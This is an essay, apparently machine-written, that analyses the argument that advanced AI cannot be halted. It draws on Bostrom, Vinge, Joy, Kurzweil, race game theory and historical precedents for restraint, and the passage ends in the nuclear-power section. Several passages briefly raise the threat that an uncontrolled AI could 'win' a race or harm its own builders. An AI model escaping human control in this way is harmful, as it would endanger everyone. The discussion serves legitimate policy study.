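# The argument that AI development cannot be halted, and open research as a response

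## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

In debates over AI policy, people who make the inevitability argument think that someone will build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human ability across most intellectual work, whatever any one actor does. They conclude that anyone worried about the dangers should try to shape the technology rather than stop it. Supporters have used the argument to defend AI safety research and regulation, and to explain why they were founding another AI company.

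People who make this argument often also say that researchers should publish their AI work openly, so that many people share the technology and outsiders can watch its progress. The founders of OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, combined the two claims in 2015. Neither claim implies the other. Someone could believe AI development cannot be stopped and want the research kept secret, or could favour both open science and a treaty against the most powerful systems.

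### The steps

The inevitability argument has four steps, and the proposal about openness adds a fifth.

1. No available action will stop the development of advanced AI.
2. If one actor abstains, another will build it.
3. The way developers build it affects how well things turn out.
4. So people who worry about advanced AI should put their effort into shaping it.
5. Open research is a good way to shape it.

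"Stop" in step 1 usually means a halt, which ends development with no planned restart. A pause stops development for a time or until developers meet some condition, and a slowdown only reduces its pace. A person can accept that a halt is unachievable and still think a five-year pause is possible and worthwhile.

Step 2 is about single actors, and it can be true when step 1 is false. Suppose ten frontier developers (the companies or state projects that build the most capable systems of their time) could each reach advanced AI. If one dropped out, little would change. A rule that binds all ten might stop the work, but it is difficult to get all ten. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that laws in most countries bring little safety if a few less scrupulous countries go ahead anyway. He added that bargaining can prevent a treaty even when every party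 would be better off if all signed, since a holdout can keep demanding more in return for signing.

Step 3 covers two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever holds powerful AI uses it for the common good. A developer who fully solved the control problem could still make the political problem worse by giving the system to a tyrant.

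Steps 2 and 3 are also in tension. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. In such a race, developers gain by being first, so they feel pressure to spend less time on safety. If that pressure is strong enough to guarantee that somebody builds the technology, it may also determine how they build it, leaving little to shape. The argument therefore works only if competition is strong enough that abstaining would not prevent the technology, but weak enough to leave developers some choice in how they build it.

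Step 4 doesn't quite follow from the first three steps. It also assumes that effort spent on shaping AI does more good than the same effort spent on pausing or slowing it, and that shaping it doesn't make the dangerous technology arrive sooner. The second assumption is awkward for anyone who tries to shape AI by building it.

Step 5 depends on what "open" means. Open publication means releasing findings, methods and often code for anyone to read and use. Open weights means releasing a trained model's numerical parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify the model. Transparency means disclosing what a system can do, how its developer tested it and what the developer plans next. A company can be transparent while withholding what others would need to build its system, and it can release weights while disclosing almost nothing about its plans. So evidence that outside scrutiny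 makes AI safer supports transparency, but it supports open publication or open weights only if the scrutiny requires them.

### Who exactly cannot stop it?

People state step 1 in three forms, and often slide between them.

In its strong form, the argument is that nobody could ever stop advanced AI. Vinge held that if superhuman intelligence is possible at all, it will come, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He accepted that it might never come, because if single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. His reason for thinking it could not be stopped was that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it only means somebody else gets there first. This is a good reason to doubt that a ban in one country would work,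 but a weaker reason to doubt a ban that all governments enforce together, and Vinge offered no separate argument for that case.

Bostrom also proposed the technological completion conjecture, a more careful version of the strong form. As Sandberg quotes it in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture is that if scientific and technological effort does not "effectively cease", all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained. The conjecture gives no date, so a capability can be certain to arrive and still be more than 150 years late. For example, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of it only in 1991, though the machining of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. Because some possible technologies could end the world, Sandberg takes the conjecture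 as a reason to coordinate to keep it from coming true, rather than a reason for resignation.

The practical form is the more modest claim that no coalition likely to exist will stop advanced AI. Bostrom took roughly this position in 2002, when he wrote that preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential is "probably impossible". He was describing a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. His conclusion may not hold if those conditions change.

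Forecasts about AI in general show a similar divide. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society, among whom they count Vinge, from people who think it merely likely. Whether the transformation will happen is a different question from whether anyone could prevent it, but their observation that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first is relevant to both. Step 2 is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because the more developers expect a rival to build the technology, the more reason each has to hurry.

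The strong and practical forms support different conclusions. Working for a halt is the better use of effort when *hV* > *s*, where *h* is the amount by which that effort raises the chance of a halt, *V* is the value of a halt, and *s* is the expected benefit of spending the same effort on shaping. The strong form sets *h* to zero, so shaping is the better use whenever it does any good at all. The practical form only makes *h* small, so the answer still depends on *V* and *s*. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, and who doubts that safety research will help much, can accept that a halt is unlikely and still campaign for one.

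The argument also has a personal form, "I cannot stop it." This is true of almost every researcher and company, and of most governments. It supports the conclusion that my leaving the field won't by itself decide whether somebody builds advanced AI. It doesn't show that a group could not stop it, because each of the ten developers in the example above could truthfully say "I cannot" even if the ten of them together could. It also doesn't show that I should join in, since a person who cannot stop a technology might still work on something else or lobby for a treaty. Bostrom noted in a parenthesis that how far "we" can affect the development of technology depends on how we define "we".

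### Joy and Kurzweil

The best-known early dispute over whether to stop took place in 2000, and AI was only part of it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, Bill Joy (2000) called for "relinquishment" of some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He thought that computing power would make an intelligent robot possible by about 2030. He worried most about self-replication and about the fact that these technologies need no rare materials or large facilities, unlike nuclear weapons, which needed both, at least for a time. He feared that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies.

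Joy rejected the idea of building defences. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators, but Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought that shields against robotics and genetic engineering would also have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threat. The remaining option he saw was to limit the technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He knew this meant questioning open access to information, which he called a bedrock value. Yet he also wanted much more transparency, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from permitted work inside commercial laboratories. "Openness" can therefore mean either open publication, which Joy had doubts about, or disclosure, which he demanded.

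His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions, which was followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The reasoning he reported was that creating such weapons would take an enormous effort, but hostile states and terrorists could then copy them easily. When a technology is hard to create but easy to copy, the first builder spares later builders most of the effort, so abstaining delays them too. Step 2 is therefore most likely to hold where rivals could build the technology just as fast by themselves.

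Joy also answered the personal form of the argument. He asked scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer badly for it. On this view, one engineer's refusal would help make a collective ban enforceable, so it is a mistake to judge the refusal only by what it achieves alone.

An early reply was *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, written in May 2000 by the philosopher Max More. He asked how anyone could prevent all companies, governments and hidden groups from working on these technologies when the world had failed to contain nuclear weapons, which are far easier to detect. He thought voluntary relinquishment was a fantasy and coerced relinquishment a nightmare. His objection to coercion is of a different kind, because there he accepts, at least for argument's sake, that somebody might enforce a ban, and objects to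 the harm it would do.

Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, gave the fullest answer. Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist whose predictions had first alarmed Joy. He agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller components across all of technology, and that many groups pursue it for different ends, so it cannot be cancelled like a single project. Abandoning it, in his view, would deny treatments to the sick and would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". It would also push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

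These points don't all support step 1. Lost treatments are a reason not to want a halt. The economic argument applies to a country that stops alone, but it is much weaker if competitors stop too. The argument about work going underground is about whether a halt is feasible, but it is most convincing for technologies that a small hidden group can develop cheaply. Kurzweil also assumed without evidence that underground work would continue unimpeded.

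He did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. His examples were a proposed guideline under which nanotechnologists would refuse to develop machines that can replicate themselves in a natural environment, and a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions, so that each machine would have to fetch its code from a secure central server. He also wanted regulation and defensive technologies. He considered computer viruses an encouraging test because, he said, defences had kept the damage to well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. The comparison is weaker than he allowed, because virus defences improved through repeated attacks that people survived, and Bostrom lists the futility of trial and error among the defining features of existential risks.

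Kurzweil says that he and Joy agreed that technology should progress but disagreed about how much of it to relinquish. That leaves many options between halting AI and leaving it alone. Someone who thinks nobody can halt AI as a field may still think governments can ban one especially dangerous kind of system, which is a way of shaping the technology.

### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom named the shaping strategy "differential technological development". It means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers, so that the protection arrives first. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Sandberg illustrates why the order matters by suggesting that the New World might have escaped its great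 epidemics if people had invented vaccines before long-range sea voyages began.

Bostrom's original list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, by which he meant machine intellect far beyond the human level. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that an early superintelligence could help with other threats, such as nanotechnology, while early nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied the strategy to AI itself, with a solution to the control problem as the protective technology that should come first. The same principle can thus be used to argue for hurrying AI or holding it back, depending on which danger one fears most and what one thinks AI would do about it.

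Despite his pessimism about bans, Bostrom advocated one in an extreme case. He imagined that a laboratory has just built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler before anyone has a defence against the weapons it could make. He argued that a coalition of states should then restrict the technology until defences exist, and should use force against countries that refuse. The scenario is urgent partly because most of the underlying research is already in the open literature, so other laboratories will soon catch up. In this scenario, open publication shortens the time available to build defences, which is the opposite of what step 5 requires.

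The philosopher Toby Ord endorsed differential technological development in *The Precipice* (2020) because preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but getting its safeguards ready sooner may be feasible. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he thinks of the precipice, his name for the era that began with the atomic bomb, as a uniquely dangerous stretch of humanity's journey, not as a cliff from which people can and should pull back.

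Half of Bostrom's strategy, though, is delay. He gave up on preventing commercially valuable technologies because he thought people could affect their rate and order. Anyone who borrows his strategy has to believe that too, so it doesn't support the claim that AI will arrive on the same date whatever anyone does.

By the start of 2015, the idea that AI development should be shaped had wide support among AI researchers. In an open letter that January, dozens of them, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, but not for a halt to development. Musk co-founded OpenAI eleven months later.

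## Why do people think AI development cannot be halted?

In 2023 and 2024, witnesses told a subcommittee of the United States Senate Judiciary Committee that AI is inevitable. The subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages of their testimony into themes. Besides inevitability, the themes were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that American companies have to build it to protect American values.

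William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software across the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that success in AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called that sum a magnet "pulling us forward". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the situation to the Gold Rush, when everyone was after gold and there were few people to enforce the law.

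Leach coded the testimony alone and illustrates each theme with selected quotations, so the study is good evidence that senators heard and repeated the claim, but weaker evidence of how many believed it. Leach also sees a contradiction in industry witnesses calling AI inevitable while warning that heavy regulation would stall it. A company could consistently believe both if it thinks strict American rules would hold back American firms while others carried on. But that belief is about one country abstaining (step 2) and doesn't show that nobody could stop AI (step 1).

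Blumenthal's comparison is also odd support for step 1. A gold rush is lawless because nobody has made or enforced rules, and he was chairing a subcommittee on technology and the law. He was predicting what people would do, not claiming that they had no choice. Russell had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, so he evidently didn't think the magnet was irresistible.

### The size of the prize

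Russell did not tell the senators how he had reached $14 quadrillion, which is over 220 times Leach's figure for the value of the US stock market. The number can be interpreted as the present value of a permanent rise in income. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $14 quadrillion today is equivalent to $700 trillion a year forever, about six times what the world economy now produces annually.

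A prize like that explains why people want advanced AI, but they want it soon mostly because they fear somebody else will get there first. At the same discount rate, waiting a year costs about 5 percent of the prize, however large it is. If a year of extra safety work raised the chance of getting the prize from 80 to 90 percent, waiting would be better even for someone who cared only about money.

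The prospect of military gain has a similar effect, and a state may also fear what a rival would do with the technology. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes an American government that sees its AI industry as critical to military dominance and a Chinese government that puts vast resources into AI research, partly for military ends. AI is also harder to give up than a single weapon. *Engines of Power*, a paper on military innovation, says that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer have arguably changed war more deeply than narrow inventions like the aircraft carrier. A state that gave up a technology of this kind would lose its civilian uses along with the weapons.

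The commercial and military arguments both assume that whoever builds advanced AI will control it and keep the gains. If no one has solved the control problem by the time the system is built, the builder may get neither the money nor the military advantage.

### Knowledge that has already spread

Dally was right about existing algorithms. Nobody can withdraw a published paper or a piece of software from circulation. But people who want to halt development are mostly worried about systems that nobody has built yet, and building those takes more than published papers. Leach argues that the largest models require nearly unfathomable amounts of data, infrastructure and energy, which only a few companies control. According to an account Leach cites, almost every start-up and AI laboratory relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing. If that is so, a government that wanted to stop the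 work would at least know which companies to start with.

Falling costs are a stronger reason to think AI development cannot be halted. As an illustration, if the cost of building a system of a given ability halved every year, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. A rule that binds a handful of giant companies would be enough at first, but by the end of the decade it would have to cover thousands of small ones. Falling costs are therefore a much better reason to doubt a permanent halt than to doubt a pause of a few years.

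They also apply more clearly to copying than to new work. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every 13 years, so each advance takes more effort than the last. If the frontier developers stopped, followers would have nothing new to copy, as in Joy's example of biological weapons. How long this would delay them depends on how much of the remaining work is new, and nobody knows how much that is for advanced AI.

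### Would somebody else discover it anyway?

People who think technology is unstoppable often point to discoveries that several people made at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz, for instance, developed calculus independently, so removing either of them would hardly have delayed it. If several researchers are similarly able to develop the ideas behind advanced AI, one researcher's refusal to work on them will make little difference.

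Some historical evidence weighs against the view that AI development cannot be halted. The essay *No True Scotland* is about premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and it concludes that there were more workable paths of development than people tend to assume. It also raises the question of whether we can learn much about the modern era from such cases, since societies that rarely met could easily develop differently, whereas AI researchers in different countries read the same papers and use similar chips.

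AI groups rely on the same papers and chips, so several of them are likely to reach the next advance at around the same time. Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that one group's departure would change little. But because the groups depend on the same resources, it doesn't show that progress would continue at the same speed if everyone lost access to new research or new chips.

### The technological completion conjecture

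The most general reason to expect advanced AI is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, the idea that continued research will eventually produce every important capability that is possible. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) explains why the short-term direction of research shouldn't affect the final result. If funders neglect some capability for a century, researchers may still reach it by an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding may improve so much that even a tiny effort is enough.

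Bostrom says the conjecture isn't a tautology and gives two ways it could be false. A technology could be physically possible but so hard to develop that even endless effort would not produce it. Or some important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though science in general continues. A permanent and successful ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second. So the conjecture can't be used as evidence that such a ban would fail, because anyone who accepts the conjecture has already assumed the ban would fail.

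If a worldwide ban has a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it has a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years, a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five hundred years. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the ban has about a 98 percent chance of lasting forever. Someone who accepts the conjecture is assuming that the yearly risk will not shrink like this. Bostrom's point about improving instruments is a reason to expect the risk to grow, though the tools for detecting violations may also improve.

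Even in the pessimistic version, where the risk stays at 1 percent, the ban will probably last for decades. Most proposals to stop or pause AI are about the next few years.

The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines. The capability to do scientific research much faster than unaided humans, for example, might come from a superhuman AI with goals of its own or from a collection of narrower tools. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. A civilisation could perhaps learn how to build a superhuman machine and decide not to build it, although his wording leaves unclear whether that would count as having obtained the capability.

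### Competition between societies

The conjecture doesn't explain who would insist on developing a dangerous technology. An explanation comes from the debate about technological determinism. Jedlička describes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes, and a weaker form, in which society influences technology too but technical momentum still matters most. He thinks neither form fits much of human history. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

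The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that both sides could be right, depending on the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one laboratory for a year will see people arguing and making choices. Someone who compares whole societies over centuries may find that the choices made little difference to where those societies ended up. Dafoe called the mechanism military–economic adaptationism, and it works by selection:

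1. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt.
2. Some technologies make the adopters richer or better at war.
3. Societies without them lose territory or influence, or copy the adopters to avoid losing.
4. After enough time, most of the remaining societies have the technology.

This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. On this account, people choose whether to go through Roland's door, but those who stay outside may soon lose that choice.

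The mechanism works only if several independent societies compete hard enough that those who fall behind suffer, and if the technology really benefits those who adopt it. A society can survive for generations after a bad choice, so the mechanism is a poor basis for predicting what a few governments will do in one decade. If one coalition became powerful enough to protect its members from everyone else, it could also give up a technology without the harm that usually comes from falling behind.

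The pressure also varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that leaders speed up the adoption of new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete. This supports Dafoe's mechanism but suggests that politics can strengthen or weaken it. Milner and Solstad focus mainly on adoption, since most states rely on technology invented abroad. A halt to advanced AI would have to stop the few states inventing it, and it is less clear that the same pressures apply to them in the same way.

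AI also differs from usual examples such as guns, which selection favours because armies with guns tend to beat armies without them. If an uncontrolled AI system would harm its builder as much as its builder's enemies, adopting it brings no competitive advantage. Competition might still push a society into building it by mistake, and if the mistake were bad enough, no cautious society would survive.

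### A game with two developers

How strongly competition pushes developers to race depends on the payoffs, which is easier to see in a game with two developers. Suppose A and B each choose whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

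Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is a dominant strategy for A because A does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and I think it is roughly what people mean when they say that competition makes AI unstoppable. Promises to pause don't help, because a developer who is certain that the other will keep its promise still gains by breaking its own.

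Now suppose that advanced AI might cause a disaster. If anyone races, then with probability *p* both developers lose 10. The expected payoffs become:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −10*p*, 4 − 10*p* |
| A races | 4 − 10*p*, −10*p* | 1 − 10*p*, 1 − 10*p* |

If B pauses, A now prefers to race only when 4 − 10*p* is greater than 3, i.e. when *p* is below 0.1. When *p* is above 0.1, mutual pause is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium for any *p*, because if B races, A faces the risk of disaster either way and gains an extra 1 by racing.

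When the risk of disaster *p* is above 0.1, there are two stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each developer expects the other to do. A should pause if the probability *q* it assigns to B pausing is greater than 0.1/*p*. With a 20 percent risk of disaster, A needs to be more than 50 percent confident that B will pause. With a 50 percent risk, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A promise to pause can be useful in this case, because a developer who believes it has no reason to cheat, but evidence that the other side has stopped is more useful.

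This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but a mutual pause can still easily fail. Suppose A thinks the risk is 2 percent and B thinks it is 50 percent. A will race even if B is certain to pause, and if B knows this, B will race too, so the less worried developer decides what happens. A developer may also ignore harm to other people. If a company counts the disaster as a loss of 2 instead of 10 because most of the victims are outsiders, *p* has to exceed 0.5 before the company will pause, even if its rival does.

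The game leaves out that there are more than two real developers, and that they act repeatedly, can watch each other, and can slow down without stopping. Still, it shows that competition alone doesn't imply that nobody can stop, and that the argument also needs some claim about the risk.

### Is AI really an arms race?

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, made a related argument in Time in May 2023. She wrote that one side in a classic arms race could, at least in theory, get ahead and win, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might, and would be less careful.

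Grace listed other facts that would change the best strategy, such as how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The game above assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which favors racing. If a second racer instead adds *d* to the probability of disaster, and B is already racing, A gains 1 by joining but loses 10*d* in expectation, so A should stay out whenever *d* is above 0.1. If *p* and *d* are both above 0.1, pausing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and neither developer needs assurance that the other will pause.

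Grace and people who think they have to race disagree mainly about how dangerous advanced AI would be. She reported that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she surveyed in 2022 put at least a 10 percent chance on extremely bad effects from high-level machine intelligence, if someone builds it. With experts this divided, some developers will sincerely believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, while others believe that racing endangers everyone, including themselves.

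She also argued that the payoffs to individuals differ from those to society. It may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters to the researchers and investors involved. I think this undermines the claim that racing is in everyone's interest but also makes the racing harder to stop, since the people who gain most from it make the decisions.

AI companies say they are racing and behave as if they are, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it. For example, people who play chess at an event where every prize is for checkers have made a mistake. Grace also compares the companies to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this isn't a good enough reason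 for a city to join in.

The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination. Treating rivals as immovable makes sense if the incentives really favour racing, but somebody might persuade rivals who have misjudged the risk. A mistaken racer who can't be persuaded is just as dangerous as one who has calculated correctly, so Grace's argument suggests that a halt is more achievable without showing that it is likely. Her earlier *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) also reached a fairly modest conclusion, that avoiding building a dangerous machine deserves at least consideration, as an alternative or a complement to building a safer one first.

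### Does the belief make itself true?

If the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other, telling everyone that AI is inevitable could help make it so. Fisher and Severini define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or surpasses humans across a range of tasks. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

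Expectations could have this effect through money as well as fear. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws on sociological work in which a promising technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which then make the promise easier to fulfil. Government policy may have a similar effect. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports on a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. The study described a "lock-in" effect, in which investments require returns and promises require fulfilment. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) warns that an us-versus-them account of AI wins support from the American government but also gives China a reason to join a risky race.

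Most of this evidence comes from reading texts. Barkett, for instance, compares two essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the method can't establish whether readers were persuaded. Talk of inevitability plausibly changes behaviour, but these sources don't measure by how much.

A good reply to the objection is that the incentives would remain even if everyone stopped believing in inevitability. A company that doubts advanced AI will ever arrive can still profit from making its next model better than its competitor's, and a general who has never heard of the singularity will still want better intelligence analysis. This differs from a bank run, where the bank is sound and only the rumour threatens it. Barkett accepts part of this reply, granting that a sceptic could reasonably read the rhetoric as rational signalling that keeps company valuations up in an expensive industry.

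The two-developer game suggests that each side is right under different conditions. When the risk of disaster is low, each developer does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, so claims that AI is inevitable make little difference. When *p* is above 0.1 and a second racer adds no danger, the outcome depends on what each developer believes the other will do, so persuading both that a pause is hopeless helps to prevent one. The people most worried about AI therefore have the most reason to be careful about calling it unstoppable.

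Developers can't bring about a pause just by being optimistic, though. A developer that pauses because it wrongly trusts its rival gets the worst payoff in the game, so it will want a way to check that the rival has paused too. How easy that is depends on the technology.

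## Have other dangerous technologies been halted, and is AI like them?

The strong form of step 1 would be less convincing if people had given up other technologies that promised large gains. Two research projects have looked for such cases.

### Choosing the cases

Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, made the widest search for precedents in *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His working list had about 160 candidates, many of which he said needed much more analysis. Some have little to do with restraint. Weavers, for example, went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody saw the opportunity. Other cases were deliberate. Governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000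 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima was never carried out.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of the harm it would do to others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they had investigated by October 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists biological weapons and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that they had not yet studied.

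Both projects searched for cases of restraint, so neither shows how often restraint succeeds. One good case is enough to refute the claim that people always build what is profitable, but estimating the odds of restraining AI would also require a list of cases where restraint failed.

Maas worries about a bias in the other direction, because people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and largely forget the ones that were proposed but never built. Suppose engineers propose 100 dangerous technologies, and governments let 60 go ahead and stop 40. If historians remember all 60 but only 10 of the 40, they will put the rate of restraint at about 14 percent (10 of 70), when it was 40 percent.

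Some of the forgotten 30 may never have been worth building, though, and those shouldn't count. Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish. For example, his list attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries would explain it too. Secrecy also causes errors, because a weapons programme that continues in secret looks from outside like one that has stopped.

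### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms. Some feared that ordinary bacteria carrying the new combinations might resist antibiotics, make toxins or cause cancer. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalls that the request dismayed many scientists but that everyone complied.

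Berg's group wanted time for a conference, which met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants decided, over some outspoken opposition, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued these in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines matched the precautions to the type of experiment. The strictest level of physical containment involved airlocks, and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

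The scientists delayed certain experiments, by seven months counting to the conference or two years counting to the guidelines, but did not try to halt the field. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The fears were mostly wrong, but nobody knew that at the time, and a short delay was a precaution with little downside.

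The guidelines had force partly because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw its support. Few people at the time had noticed how much money was at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts how the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen, who also signed Berg's letter, submitted an invention disclosure to the university's licensing office a month before the letter appeared. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later disputes, because they involve more economic self-interest and deeper ethical conflicts, and AI now involves a great deal of both.

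### Editing human embryos

Scientists tried something similar with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. According to *Trust in Science*, they again moved from informal discussions to a published letter calling for a ban, and then to a conference. But this time a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, went against that call. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. In *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, Foong (2025) reports that the Chinese government then changed the law and that He Jiankui served three years in jail. He has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

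Heritable editing, which makes changes that children can pass on, is still widely restricted. American law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. A Chinese guideline prohibits research on edited embryos for reproductive purposes, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’*. In May 2025, three scientific and industry societies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to normalise the practice. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that had considered editing embryos for use in pregnancies, one of which closed in March 2026, according to its co-founder.

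The Progress Educational Trust's *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* quotes an embryo-editing company that uses step 2 to argue against a moratorium, claiming that an American ban would only push research into countries with less oversight. He Jiankui's experiment fits that prediction poorly. It took place in China, but the government there jailed him and tightened the law, and no rush of imitators followed.

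So far, this is a delay with one known breach. It is also a fairly easy test of restraint, because edited children would give a state no military advantage for decades, if ever, and the three societies say nobody has shown that the technique works without adverse effects.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports 188 member states and no documented case since then of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But the treaty has no provisions for verification, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify.

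The Soviet Union signed the treaty but went on developing biological weapons in secret, so the American renunciation that Joy admired didn't persuade America's main rival to stop. The treaty did end open development. According to Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, no country openly has a biological weapons programme now.

A treaty that prevents the use of a weapon is valuable even if some parties keep a secret arsenal, because the arsenal does most of its harm only if somebody uses it or it leaks. But an AI system that its builders can't control would be dangerous as soon as they built and ran it, even in secret.

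### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test of whether people will give up a commercially attractive technology, because it already worked when some countries turned against it. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), Heninger describes how American regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes when a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. When he wrote, the United States had completed no reactor begun after 1978, apart from two started in 2013.

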